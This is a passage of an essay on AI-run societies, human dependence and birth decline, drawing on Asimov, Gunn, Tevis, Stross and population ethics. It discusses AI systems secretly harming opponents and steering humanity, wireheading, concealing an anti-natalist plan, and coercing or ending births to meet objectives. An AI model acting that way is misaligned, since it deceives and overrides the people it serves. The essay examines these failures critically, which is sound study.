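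The Solarians' loss is different. Elijah Baley, a detective from Earth, concludes that they have given up cooperation, which made every other human achievement possible. Even on the child farm, a human being has to supervise, because an ordinary robot will not discipline a child. The First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm, and an ordinary robot cannot weigh a small hurt now against a benefit years later. Campbell's Machine could, and it caused suffering on a terrible scale for the sake of a later benefit.

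Asimov extended the diagnosis to the other Spacer worlds in *The Robots of Dawn* (1983). Han Fastolfe, a roboticist on the planet Aurora, thinks his people have become too comfortable and too careful of their long lives to settle new planets, so he wants people from Earth to do it. His rivals would rather send robots ahead to build finished worlds. Fastolfe expects those worlds would stagnate as Aurora has.

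In *Robots and Empire* (1985), Earth's emigrants are spreading through the galaxy, and Solaria seems to have no people left, only millions of robots. But in *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Asimov reveals that the Solarians had gone underground and altered their bodies so that each could reproduce alone. They have again deliberately limited their number, this time to about 1,200.

*Robots and Empire* also contains Asimov's own version of withdrawal. The robot Giskard allows a plot that will slowly make Earth radioactive, because he believes that people forced to leave will recover their vigour. He cannot be sure of the benefit, and the strain of breaking the First Law destroys him. His prediction comes true, and the later Galactic Empire has quadrillions of people and hardly any robots.

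In Asimov's earlier story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers called the Machines run the world economy, and war and famine have ended. The World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, finds that the Machines have been making small errors, all of which damage people who oppose them. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains that the errors are deliberate, because the Machines have extended the First Law from individuals to humanity. Since humanity needs them, they quietly remove threats to themselves.

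A Solarian's robots look after one person, and none of them is responsible for the size of the population. The Machines are responsible for everyone, so they could treat a fall in births as a harm and correct it without telling anyone. But Calvin says only the Machines know what is best for humanity. She says it might be a simpler, pastoral world with fewer people, and that the Machines would then steer towards it, preferably in secret. So the population could shrink even under a caretaker that looks after all of humanity, and people who had stopped running their own economy would find it hard to object.

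### Enfeeblement outside fiction

The modern name for this worry is enfeeblement. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), list it among the ways AI could do lasting damage. As AI becomes faster and cheaper than people, organisations hand it more decisions to keep up. People then have little reason to acquire knowledge or skills, know-how erodes, and humanity can no longer govern itself.

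Russell bases his version on how knowledge survives. He estimates that about 100 billion people have together spent a trillion years learning and teaching. Until now each generation had to do this, because books are useless until somebody understands them. Machines that can apply the knowledge themselves remove the practical reason to pass it on, and if people stopped teaching it, starting again would be very hard. He calls this a tragedy of the commons, because years of study to match a machine may seem pointless to any one person, but if everyone reasons that way, humanity loses its independence. He thinks the remedy has to be cultural, since machine design can't make people want to learn.

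Neither work predicts that births will fall. Both mention the film *WALL-E* (2008), whose passengers have grown so fat and idle aboard an automated spaceship that they can barely stand, although the ship has a nursery full of babies.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, gives some early evidence of skill loss. The researchers studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The doctors were experienced, which makes the drop more striking. But the study did not randomly assign patients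 to the two periods, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop, and three months is too short to show whether the skill comes back.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a randomised experiment they ran for the AI company Anthropic. They asked 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an AI assistant. In a test afterwards, without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. Those with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could have been due to chance. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better in the test than those who had it write the code.

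This second result is closer to Russell's concern, because the developers never acquired the skill. But the study covered only one small group and one software library, and it tested the developers on the same day. Both studies provide little evidence about a whole society over generations, and people have let many skills go without harm. The danger Russell describes begins when nobody is left to teach a skill. Few people can now shoe a horse, for example, but anyone who needs to can still learn from a farrier.

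### Low births or no way back

The stories give little support to the claim that dependence on machines causes low births. Among these writers, only Campbell in "Twilight" clearly shows births failing in a population that has lost its drive, and he attributes the failure to sterility. Enfeeblement could reduce births fairly directly, because raising a child is long and tiring, and people who have never had to make an effort might not want to do it. But machines could do most of the tiring work, as they do on Solaria, and having a baby takes little learned skill.

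The stories make a much better case that dependence prevents recovery. To reverse a decline on purpose, people have to notice it, find the cause, agree on what to do and then change the law or the machines. The last people in "Twilight" have lost count of the years, and in Forster's story people's complaints get no further than a committee. Enfeeblement therefore supports the premise, in the argument about extinction by contentment, that nothing else reverses the decline. It gives much less support to the premise that satisfied people have too few children.

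Even so, enfeeblement rules out only a recovery that somebody has to plan. Births can also rise because many couples separately decide to have another child, which doesn't require them to understand the machines.

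## Pleasures, drugs and artificial partners in place of children

Births can recover without a plan only if there are still couples who might want another child. In some stories few couples are left, because machines offer people something they like better than a partner or a family.

These substitutes affect births in different ways. An artificial experience can take up a person's whole life, while an artificial partner replaces only one relationship. A drug can act on the body, so it may end births even if the people taking it want children.

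### Machines that supply dreams

Laurence Manning and Fletcher Pratt's "The City of the Living Dead" is an early example, published in the May 1930 issue of *Science Wonder Stories* according to Author Wars' bibliographic page for the story. Machines do all the work, and people are so bored that they have themselves wired to other machines, which feed imaginary adventures straight into their nerves. A visitor from an isolated mountain valley finds them lying motionless in their city. People wired into separate dreams cannot conceive, so births there would end without anyone deciding to stop having children.

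In Arthur C. Clarke's "The Lion of Comarre" (1949), a young man named Richard Peyton searches for a hidden city whose residents lie asleep, having dreams made to suit them. Comarre holds only people who wanted to retire from the world. Outside it, humanity carries on much as before, and Peyton leaves. If most people never try a dream machine, it can be irresistible to its users and still have little effect on the population.

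### From a happiness business to sealed cells

James Gunn's *The Joy Makers* shows how a whole society might end up inside such machines. Gunn published its three parts as magazine stories in 1955 and combined them into a novel in 1961, according to the review site Science Fiction Ruminations.

At the start of the novel, Joshua Hunt, the unhappy president of an electronics company, keeps seeing advertisements for Hedonics, Inc., which claims to have discovered a science of happiness. He visits its office, where a chair cures his physical ailments for a small fee. The company then offers him happiness for life if he gives it everything he owns and lets it manage his affairs. People can still refuse at this stage, and Hunt does, but Kirkus Reviews (1983) notes that the company won't let him change his mind later.

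By 2035, nobody can, and everyone lives under the care of practitioners called Hedonists, who act as doctor, teacher and priest. They prevent suicides, order plastic surgery for the unhappy, and lobotomise people they cannot cure, on the grounds that one person's misery might spread to others.

Yet this society still has children. One Hedonist, Morgan, teaches a class of young children, and his profession's work includes preparing unhappy young women for marriage. Universal, compulsory happiness has not ended births, which counts against the premise that satisfied people have too few children. Morgan's kind of happiness depends partly on the discipline of controlling one's own feelings, and it leaves room for families.

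Then new machines that can surround a person with a perfect illusion make his profession unnecessary, because nobody has to learn how to be happy. The government plans to get rid of the Hedonists. Kirkus Reviews describes the change as pleasure replacing happiness. Morgan escapes to Venus with his girlfriend.

In the last part, settlers on Venus still practise Morgan's version of hedonics, adapted to a hard life in which nobody can promise happiness. Mechanical duplicates of human beings start appearing among them and blowing themselves up. D'Glas M'Gregor travels to Earth to find out why. The streets are empty. Almost everyone floats in fluid in a sealed cell, an artificial womb for adults, while a huge computer called the Council feeds them fantasies and tends their bodies. He meets only one person living outside the cells, a young woman.

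### Whose happiness counts

D'Glas destroys the Council, a computer whose purpose is to "make everyone happy", by telling it that it has to be happy too. He doesn't need to damage it or reverse its purpose, because that purpose doesn't define who "everyone" is.

The instruction is dangerous only on further assumptions. Suppose the Council looks after three billion people who each score 10 out of 10, for a total of 30 billion. If it counts itself as one more person, it can add at most another 10, and it has no reason to neglect anybody. But if its own happiness has no upper limit, it would always score more by using power on itself than on a human dreamer. The same thing happens if the Council must make itself happy before it does anything else. It could then generate its own signal of success, a failure known as *wireheading*, and leave the cells untended.

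An objective of this kind can therefore go wrong if it doesn't define who counts or how much each of them counts. If a programmer fixed the list of beneficiaries but set no limit on each one's score, the machine could still serve one of them to everyone else's detriment.

It is also unclear whether the order covers people not yet born. A computer that can keep adults alive in artificial wombs could probably grow babies in them, but doing so wouldn't raise the score of anyone in a cell. The order doesn't specify whether people may decline, either. If the duplicates on Venus are there to extend the Council's care, then "everyone" includes settlers who never asked for it but excludes their possible grandchildren.

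Gunn may also have left the hero's victory in doubt. Science Fiction Ruminations calls the ending deliberately too sweet and compares it to the work of Philip K. Dick, whose characters often cannot tell whether their world is real. This allows an unpleasant reading in which the Council is still running and has given D'Glas the experience of defeating it. A machine that judged its work by how people felt would count that as a success. D'Glas would be unable to tell, just like anyone in Nozick's experience machine.

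### Lovers who never refuse

Charles Stross's novel *Saturn's Children* (2008) begins long after the last human has died. Its heroine, Freya Nakamichi-47, is a robot courtesan from a line designed to please humans, but she first woke about a century after they were gone. She has nobody to serve, and at the start of the book she is thinking about suicide.

None of the robots in the novel knows exactly what happened to humanity, as the blog SelfAwarePatterns points out. The book implies only that people built machines to do all the work, withdrew into private pleasures and lost interest in the outside world, including in having children. Those pleasures may have included artificial lovers, but they may also have included drugs or dreams, so the novel doesn't establish that robots like Freya ended humanity by being better company than other people.

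One commenter on SelfAwarePatterns finds it hard to believe that the robots wouldn't know. The objection is reasonable, since the robots were running everything at the time and should have kept records. But if births fell for two centuries without a war or plague, those records would show the population each year but not why so few people had wanted children.

Stross does show why an artificial partner might be hard to compete with. Freya would have no choice but to fall in love with any human being she met. A human partner may refuse, leave or want something different, and living with one requires compromise. Someone used to a companion who never refuses might find an ordinary relationship tiresome. But Freya's owner could still want a child.

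The robots in *Saturn's Children* must also put human needs before their own, under rules like Asimov's, but humanity still died out. A rule against harming people gives a robot no reason to intervene when a contented owner dies of old age without children.

The television comedy *Futurama* tells the same story in two minutes. In "I Dated a Robot" (2001), Fry, a young man, falls for a robot carrying a copy of the actress Lucy Liu's personality. His friends make him watch an old educational film in which a teenager called Billy prefers kissing a robot Marilyn Monroe to visiting the girl next door. The narrator explains that Billy would normally deliver newspapers to earn money to buy her dinner, in the slim hope of sex. With a robot at home, he stops bothering. Everybody else does the same, and there are no more scientists or sports stars, because, according to the narrator, all of civilisation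 was an effort to impress possible partners. The film ends eighty years later, when aliens destroy the planet.

The joke assumes that people achieve things in order to attract each other, and it has little to do with births. It is closer to Campbell's worry about lost curiosity than to a theory of why families shrink, and the writers need the aliens to complete the destruction.

### The pills in *Mockingbird*

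In Walter Tevis's novel *Mockingbird* (1980), robots look after the few people left in twenty-fifth-century New York, who watch television and take tranquillisers called sopors. No children are being born. Penguin Random House's description of the book says that automation brought endless leisure and that the masses turned to drugs and electronic bliss, in a world without art, children or reading. On its own, this description makes the novel seem like another story about pleasure, in which people have lost interest in having families.

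People in *Mockingbird* take pills to feel calm. The pills also make them apathetic and infertile, according to *Mockingbird (Tevis novel)*, an encyclopedia article, and Kirkus Reviews (1979) calls the population "sterile and servile". Anyone who wanted a child would be unable to have one.

The novel's own account is more mixed. Science Fiction Ruminations quotes its list of six causes of the shrinking population. Two of them, fear of overpopulation and the perfection of sterilisation techniques, suggest a deliberate policy. The other four are closer to the causes in Gunn and Stross: the disappearance of the family, a preoccupation with inner experience, a loss of interest in children and a wish to avoid responsibility. Tevis's people may well have wanted fewer children before they were sterilised, but once everybody takes the pills, nobody can tell how many they would have had.

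According to a reader's review, *Mockingbird* (vel veeter, 2020), Mary Lou is allergic to the drugs. She meets Paul Bentley, who has taught himself to read from old films, and he gives up his pills as well. They fall in love, she becomes pregnant, and she refuses to give up the baby. Their story is something like a test of what happens without the drugs. Being off them was enough for this couple to conceive a child, though one fictional couple can't show what millions would do.

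Robert Spofforth, the robot who separates them, has a reason to want no more babies. He is the most advanced robot ever built and the dean of a nearly lifeless university. He has lived for centuries and longs to die, but his programming forbids suicide, and SFcrowsnest reports that he cannot die until every human being is dead. Every birth therefore prolongs his life, and Mary Lou's daughter could add eighty years or more.

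Tevis reveals the link between Spofforth's wish to die and the falling population only late in the book, and a commenter on Science Fiction Ruminations calls it "a strong reveal". A robot with Spofforth's motive would not have to sterilise anyone. If an earlier generation had already put a contraceptive in the pills for fear of overcrowding, he could leave it there long after the danger had passed. Hardly anyone else could fix the problem, because people no longer read and most of the other robots are barely competent. Spofforth is eventually able to die without human extinction. His programming stops him from jumping off the Empire State Building, but Mary Lou and Bentley help him over the edge.

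*Mockingbird* is also a poor example of a satisfied society. Its people set fire to themselves in groups, and Goodreads reviewers quote a scene in which three of them burn in a restaurant booth, too drugged to feel pain. The robots also provide for people badly. One factory makes only defective toasters, which it melts down to make more of them.

### Chosen and administered childlessness

*Chosen childlessness* means that people who could have children decide not to, while *administered childlessness* means that somebody else, or a system nobody is supervising, takes away their ability to have them. The population may fall at the same speed in both cases, but the cases differ in what the fall shows about people's wishes and in how someone could reverse it.

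Science fiction has a separate tradition of stories about childlessness imposed by the state. *The coldest of all cold monsters*, by Grech, Vassallo and Callus, surveys stories in which a government makes people infertile, usually to limit the population or to control who reproduces. Such a government can sterilise its citizens whether or not they live in luxury or are content.

Consent can also be partial. A person in *Mockingbird* chooses to take a sopor, much as Hunt might have chosen to sign his life over to Hedonics. But someone who takes the pill to be calm, without knowing that it causes infertility, hasn't agreed to be infertile. The infertility could fairly be called a choice only if the person knew about it and was free to refuse the pill.

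The argument about extinction by contentment depends on satisfied people having too few children, which *Mockingbird* does not show. Its characters are not satisfied, and infertility would stop births even if everyone wanted three children. Births could resume only if someone changed the pills. Where people choose not to have children, raising the birth rate would instead mean changing what they want, or giving people better conditions for having the children they already want.

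### Does a substitute for sex or company lower births?

Most of these stories assume that anything that satisfies people's desire for sex or company will also stop them having children, which follows only if births depend on those desires.

Kurt Vonnegut's "Welcome to the Monkey House" (1968) makes the assumption explicit. The world has 17 billion people, and the government requires everyone to take pills that numb the body from the waist down. The pills remove the pleasure of sex but leave people fertile, so the government relies on people losing interest. In *Mockingbird*, by contrast, official slogans recommend quick sex, and there are no births. Together, the two stories separate desire, sex and fertility, which usually go together.

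Contraception already separates sex from births in real life. A couple can have sex for thirty years and have no children, or have two when they planned to. Where contraception is cheap and reliable, most births come from a decision to have a child, or at least not to prevent one. A robot lover doesn't remove the wish to raise a child.

Not every birth is planned, however. Nearly half of pregnancies worldwide are unintended, although about six in ten of those end in abortion. A substitute that reduced sex between people would prevent some unplanned births. Suppose women in some country have 1.6 children on average, and a quarter of those births are unplanned. If artificial partners prevented all the unplanned births but none of the planned ones, the average would fall to 1.2, which would speed up the decline considerably.

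Artificial partners would reduce births more by providing company than by providing sex, because most people who want a child also want someone to raise it with. If 80 of 100 women want two children each and the other 20 want none, they will have 160 children if they all get what they want. If so many men prefer artificial partners that a quarter of the 80 never find anyone and remain childless, the total falls to 120, even though no woman wants fewer children than before. Some of these women might use a sperm donor instead, and post-scarcity would weaken the effect by supplying household robots as well as artificial partners, since the robots would make it easier to raise a child alone.

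A pleasure can also lower births by delaying them. Someone may want a child eventually but prefer not to have one this year. Suppose a woman has a 10 per cent chance each year of deciding to have a child, and has 15 years in which to decide. The chance that she ever decides to is about 79 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁵). If an absorbing entertainment halves the yearly chance to 5 per cent, the chance that she ever decides to drops to about 54 per cent. She then has a good chance of ending up childless without ever choosing to be or losing the wish for a child. I find this the most believable version of the mechanism, since it doesn't require anybody to prefer a machine to a child. The effect weakens if medicine extends the years in which people can have children.

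Nobody knows how strong any of these effects would be with the machines in the stories, and what we know about today's AI companions is only weak evidence of it. But if people have children mainly because they want children, the strongest substitute would be an artificial child. Tevis includes robot children who visit the zoo in *Mockingbird*. Brian Aldiss centres "Supertoys Last All Summer Long" (1969) on a robot child, in an overcrowded world where couples need official permission to have a baby. Monica Swinton lives with David, a robot boy who believes he is her son and wants her to love him, but she is overjoyed when she learns that she and her husband have won the parenthood lottery.

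## What a machine told to maximise welfare would do about births

What a welfare-maximising machine would do about births depends on whose welfare it counts. If it counted only people already alive, Monica Swinton's joy at winning the parenthood lottery would still give it a reason to let her have a baby. It would have no such reason in *Saturn's Children*, where the last people seem to have lost interest in children. If it also counted the baby's welfare, it might favour births in both cases.

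Suppose a machine looks after 1,000 people and has to choose between two plans. It scores each person's whole life with a single number, and a life that scores below zero is not worth living.

- Plan A: the 1,000 living people have a welfare of 90 each, and nobody has any more children.
- Plan B: the 1,000 living people have a welfare of 80 each, because raising children costs them something. Ten more generations of 1,000 people follow, also with a welfare of 80 each.

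### Different ways of adding up

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. In *Population axiology*, Hilary Greaves surveys its main theories and gives formulas for several. In the table below, n is the number of people who ever live, w is their average welfare, c is a fixed critical level and s is the average amount of suffering in a life.

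| View | Score | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | n × w | 90,000 | 880,000 | B |
| Average | w | 90 | 80 | A |
| Person-affecting | Total welfare of those who exist under both plans | 90,000 | 80,000 | A |
| Critical level, c = 85 | n × (w − c) | 5,000 | −55,000 | A |
| Critical level, c = 50 | n × (w − c) | 40,000 | 330,000 | B |
| Negative utilitarian | −(n × s) | −10,000 | −220,000 | A |

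On the total view, the better outcome is the one with the larger sum of welfare. Plan B lowers the combined welfare of the living by 10,000 points, but the later generations add 800,000.

On the average view, the outcome with higher welfare per person is better, which favours Plan A if these 1,000 people are the first who ever lived. Counting people who lived earlier can reverse this. If a million people had already lived and died with an average welfare of 50, the average over everyone would be about 50.04 under Plan A and 50.33 under Plan B, so Plan B would be better. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves a general version of this result. When a choice leaves a large enough background population unaffected, the average view and many others that do not simply add up welfare agree with some view that does. A machine told to maximise average human welfare would therefore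 need a rule on whether to count the dead, and its policy on births could depend on how happy people were centuries ago.

Another way to average is to take the average welfare of the people alive at each moment and add up those averages over time. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares this with other objectives that an AI in control of the world might have. With no discount for later generations, Plan A would score 90 for its single generation and Plan B would score 11 × 80, or 880. A machine with this objective would have a strong reason to keep humanity going but no reason to keep the population large. Growiec and Prettner expect it to prefer a small population, which it could achieve by anything from birth control to killing.

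The person-affecting view is based on the idea that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Greaves quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's 1973 slogan: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Under Plan A, the living gain 10 points each, and the later generations lose nothing because they never exist.

Turning the slogan into a complete theory has proved difficult. The philosopher John Broome pointed out that if adding a child with a welfare of 5 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding the same child with a welfare of 100, then the two additions must be equally good, which is absurd. A machine could instead count only people who already exist, but it would then give no weight to the next generation's welfare, even if that generation was certain to be born. If it counted everyone who will exist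 whatever it decides, it would protect children who are already certain to come, but would have no reason to bring about any others.

Critical-level views are a variant of the total view in which an extra person improves the outcome only if that person's welfare is above a critical level. If that level is 85, every life in Plan B counts as a loss of 5 points, even though the people living them may be glad to be alive. The verdict in this example changes at a critical level of 79.

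A high critical level has another problem. With c at 85, adding 10,000 people with a welfare of 80 makes things worse by 50,000 points, while adding 100 people in agony, at −100 each, makes things worse by only 18,500. A machine that had to do one or the other would create the people in agony. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion, and the average view leads to it too. Critical-range views replace the single level with a band. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* explains that a new life inside the band makes the population neither better nor worse, but not exactly as good either. With a band from 50 to 85, these views could not rank Plans A and B, so a machine that needs a ranking would have no instruction to follow.

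Strict negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They would prefer Plan A because every extra life adds some suffering. A welfare score does not show how much suffering a life contains, so the table uses assumed figures: 100 points of happiness per life, minus 10 points of suffering in Plan A and 20 in Plan B. A milder version counts happiness as well but gives suffering more weight. With these figures, Plan B is better unless a point of suffering counts for more than about 4.8 times as much as a point of happiness.

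### What childlessness costs the living

The example so far assumes that the people in Plan A do not mind having no children. If childlessness instead lowers each person's welfare by x points, through loneliness, disappointment or grief that humanity is ending, Plan A gives each living person 90 − x, while Plan B still gives 80. A person-affecting machine switches to Plan B once x exceeds 10.

The argument about extinction by contentment depends on this number. Even if the machine's objective leaves out the unborn, births end only if people lose less by having no children than by raising them.

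The stories keep x low in different ways. Stross's humans have other pleasures, and Tevis's are too drugged to feel much. Helena in *R.U.R.*, by contrast, has a large x because she grieves for the child she never had, and a machine that served a world of Helenas would do all it could to help them conceive. The size of x also depends on the theory of welfare. A tranquilliser that removes a woman's grief reduces her x to nothing for a hedonist but not for a desire theorist. A machine that could alter people's desires could lower x itself.

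Abundance also changes the figure that x has to exceed. The 10 points represent what living people give up to have children, such as sleep, time and money. If household robots cut that loss to 2 points, x would need to exceed only 2.

People would also differ in how much they would lose. If 400 of the 1,000 would lose 30 points each and the rest nothing, the average loss is 12 and the machine chooses Plan B. If only 300 would lose 30 points, the average is 9 and it chooses Plan A. A sensible machine would look for a third plan in which those who want children have them and the others don't. But if 200 couples had two children each, the next generation would number only 400, so the population could fall steeply even if everyone had the family they wanted.

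### The same choice in every generation

Plan A ends births at once, but a machine that serves whoever is alive can reach almost the same result gradually. Suppose that in each generation it can raise everyone's welfare from 80 to 90 by halving the number of children. The first 1,000 people would gain 10 points each, so the machine halves births. The 500 children count fully once they are born, so it makes the same choice for them, and they get 90 each as well. After ten halvings about one person is left.

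Roughly 2,000 people will have lived, each with a welfare of 90 instead of the 80 they would have had under Plan B. Total welfare is about 180,000 points, far below Plan B's 880,000, because the people who would have had the missing points were never born.

Repeating the choice can also keep humanity alive. If childlessness lowers each generation's welfare by 12 points, the machine chooses Plan B every time, and the population holds steady even though the machine gives no weight to the future. Survival then depends on how much each generation minds childlessness. Suppose each generation had a 95 per cent chance of minding enough, and one that did not would have no children at all, leaving nobody to reverse the choice. The chance of getting through ten such choices would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

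Such a machine might end up with a person-affecting objective even if its builders never chose one. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, warns that a machine which learns what to value from human feedback pools the preferences of people who already exist, which could lead to what economists call dictatorship of the present. Nobody can collect feedback from the unborn. Living people can care about their descendants, and a good learning system would pick that up, but it would protect the descendants only as far as the living cared about them.

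A rule against harming people would not help much either. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) tested language models on moral dilemmas and found that they strongly reject harming some people to benefit others and strongly endorse impartial concern for everyone's good. Neither attitude is enough to choose between Plans A and B, because Plan A harms nobody and impartial concern for everyone leaves open whether "everyone" includes people who may never exist.

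### Why the total view is no safeguard

A machine that counted the unborn fully, instead of ignoring them, would have a reason to force people to have children they did not want. On the total view, Plan B wins by 790,000 points, and no amount of contentment among the living would change that. The later generations contribute 800,000 points, so the machine would still choose Plan B even if having the children reduced every living person to −700.

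Derek Parfit identified the best-known difficulty with the total view. A million people with a welfare of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, would have a higher total than Plan B's 880,000 points. For any population of flourishing people, the total view implies that some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Growiec and Prettner argue that an AI maximising total welfare would move towards such a population if it could control population size and distribute consumption freely.

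The total view alone does not imply that the machine would create a huge population with barely good lives, because supporting people takes resources. Suppose the machine has a million units of resources, and a person needs 10 units to reach a welfare of 1 and 20 units to reach 60. It could support 100,000 people at 1, for a total of 100,000, or 50,000 people at 60, for a total of 3 million, so it would choose the smaller, better-off population. The Repugnant Conclusion shows that the total view ranks some imaginary populations strangely, but a machine would create such a population only if barely good lives gave the most welfare for the resources available.

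The same reasoning about resources leads to a more serious danger, because human beings may be an inefficient way to produce welfare. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider conscious software that could copy itself in moments, think thousands of times faster than a person and enjoy pleasures that never fade through boredom. If welfare consists of satisfied preferences, engineers could build minds whose preferences are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. In one of their illustrations, the energy that keeps a person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

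Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a simple utilitarian would have to transfer all resources to such digital minds and let humanity perish once humans were no longer useful. The machine would not need to kill anyone to begin this. If the same resources could support either one human child or 120 digital lives of equal quality, it would choose the digital lives. Human births would therefore stop on the total view as well, because digital lives would produce more welfare from the same resources.

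The argument requires digital minds to have welfare, and nobody knows whether they could. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that theories of welfare may disagree about the same future, since a digital mind might have strong desires but few conscious experiences. The survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts how long after the first digital mind the combined welfare capacity of all such minds would match that of a thousand, a million, a billion or a trillion humans. Answering requires comparing welfare across very different kinds of mind, and it is uncertain whether that can be done.

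*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the further objection that Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries as individuals that turn resources into welfare better than any human can, but rest part of their case on digital minds being numerous. A large number of ordinary minds can outweigh humanity without any one of them having a stronger claim than a person. This distinction matters to someone who thinks a very large need should come before many small ones, but not to a machine that only adds up welfare.

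Restricting the objective to human welfare would exclude digital minds if the machine understood "human" as its builders did, though a scanned copy of a human brain would be hard to classify. Shulman and Bostrom defend the principle that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI that supports human flourishing, argues that the calculation may have to include artificial minds, and that human prosperity must be weighed against the flourishing of animals. The restriction therefore protects human births by leaving out beings who might matter just as much.

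A person-affecting machine would have no reason to create digital minds for their own sake. But once somebody else created them, they would be among the existing beings it served, and the protection would no longer apply.

Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise that gives 99.99 per cent of resources to digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. They estimate that this would be about 99.99 per cent as good as the best outcome on the total view. For humans, it could be more than 90 per cent as good as the best they could hope for, because digital minds would make the world so rich. The compromise would suit nearly everybody, but a strict maximiser would reject it because it is about 0.01 per cent worse than the best outcome.

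### Metzinger's benevolent machine

The machines considered so far end births because they ignore the unborn or can get more welfare elsewhere. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger describes one that ends them out of concern for the unborn. Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, offers the scenario as a thought experiment and gives it no probability. Anti-natalism is the view that it is bad to bring people into existence, and its supporters generally oppose killing anyone who already exists. His machine reasons roughly as follows:

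1. The machine knows more than people do about facts and reasons better about ethics, and people recognise this.
2. It is benevolent and respects the values people gave it, including the wish to maximise happiness.
3. It discovers that conscious creatures suffer much more than they realise, and almost never achieve even a neutral balance over their lives.
4. It finds that suffering has an urgency that happiness lacks. People already accept that helping someone in pain matters more than making a happy person happier. The machine infers that their deepest value is to minimise suffering.
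5. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
6. It concludes that not existing is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.
7. People cannot accept this because evolution has given them an "existence bias", which makes them cling to life whatever it contains.

The machine then decides to act benevolently. Metzinger does not describe what it does, though he discusses an attempt to persuade humanity to end its existence peacefully.

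Metzinger doubts the third premise. Meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain might give people lives with a positive balance, and the machine could help bring this about. In this case, which he calls Scenario 2, human births could continue, but wild animals would still suffer, and he thinks even a superintelligence might be unable to end that. The premise is also hard to test. If people report that they are glad to be alive, the machine can attribute their reports to existence bias, so it needs other evidence about how their lives feel. Metzinger doesn't supply any, though a thought experiment doesn't require it.

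The fourth premise goes beyond giving suffering priority and gives it all the weight. Someone can think treating a burn is more urgent than handing out ice cream without thinking ice cream is worthless. If suffering counts double, a life with 100 points of happiness and 20 of suffering still has a net value of 60. Metzinger asks whether his machine would give suffering absolute or only relative priority, and the scenario depends on the answer.

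The sixth premise also doesn't follow from the fifth. If nobody can suffer from not existing, nobody can benefit from it either, because people who never exist have no interests for the machine to serve. To recommend an end to births, the machine must also assume that preventing suffering is good even when nobody exists to benefit, while failing to create happiness is not bad. Some philosophers defend that asymmetry, but the machine would have to argue for it.

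Lukas Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, questions the first two premises. He thinks there is no uniquely correct way to teach a machine ethics, so its conclusions depend on what its makers put in. If it learned people's values from their choices, it would treat those choices as correct by definition, so it could never conclude that their wish to live was a bias. If it tried to work out what better-informed people would want, its makers would have to decide how to resolve the inconsistencies in each person's values. Gloor also thinks a machine that considers only suffering and happiness misses people's life goals and what gives their lives meaning. He asks whether people would rule out such a result before switching the machine on, or leave open the possibility that it understood their values better than they did.

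Metzinger expects humanity to declare war on any machine that announced such a conclusion. The war would cause great suffering, so a machine meant to prevent suffering would do better to keep quiet and let contented people have fewer children. The result would look like an ordinary depopulation scenario.

A machine that strictly minimised suffering would also reject Plan A. The plan still contains 10,000 points of suffering, and painlessly killing all 1,000 people would avoid most of it. Anti-natalists reject killing because they believe that people have rights. Unless the machine's objective included those rights, it would have no reason to let people live out their lives.

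### Adding a target for births

The obvious fix is to tell the machine to maximise the welfare of living people while keeping the total fertility rate at 2.1. It then cannot choose Plan A, even if people hardly mind being childless.

The machine's next step depends on why births are low. If people want more children than they have, it can build houses, help couples to meet, treat infertility and look after babies at night, all of which also benefits the living. But suppose it has removed every obstacle and 1,000 women still want only 1.4 children each on average. To reach the target, it needs 700 births that nobody wants. It could pay people to have more children, keep working to change their opinions until they wanted more, or make contraception hard to get. It could also assign births as a duty, as Asimov's Solarians do, or grow babies in artificial wombs and raise them in nurseries like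 Forster's. If the target is an absolute requirement, all of these are permitted, and the machine will choose whichever harms the living least.

Romania tried the third method in 1966, when its total fertility rate was about 1.9. The government banned most abortions, and modern contraceptives were scarce. The rate nearly doubled within a year, then fell back over the following years as people found ways around the law. Many women died after illegal abortions.

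A machine given a numerical target may also meet it in unintended ways. Growiec and Prettner cite Goodhart's Law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. A machine told to maintain the number of births could do so without ensuring that anyone will love the children. One told to maintain the number of people could refuse to let anybody die, much as Forster's Machine refuses Vashti's requests for euthanasia.

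Limits on reproduction are better understood than minimums. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds able to copy themselves might need permits, or might have to post a bond to support their copies. They argue that humans would accept similar rules if anyone could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste. A minimum would demand more of people than a limit does, because somebody would have to conceive, carry and raise each required child. That burden would fall mainly on women unless machines took over pregnancy.

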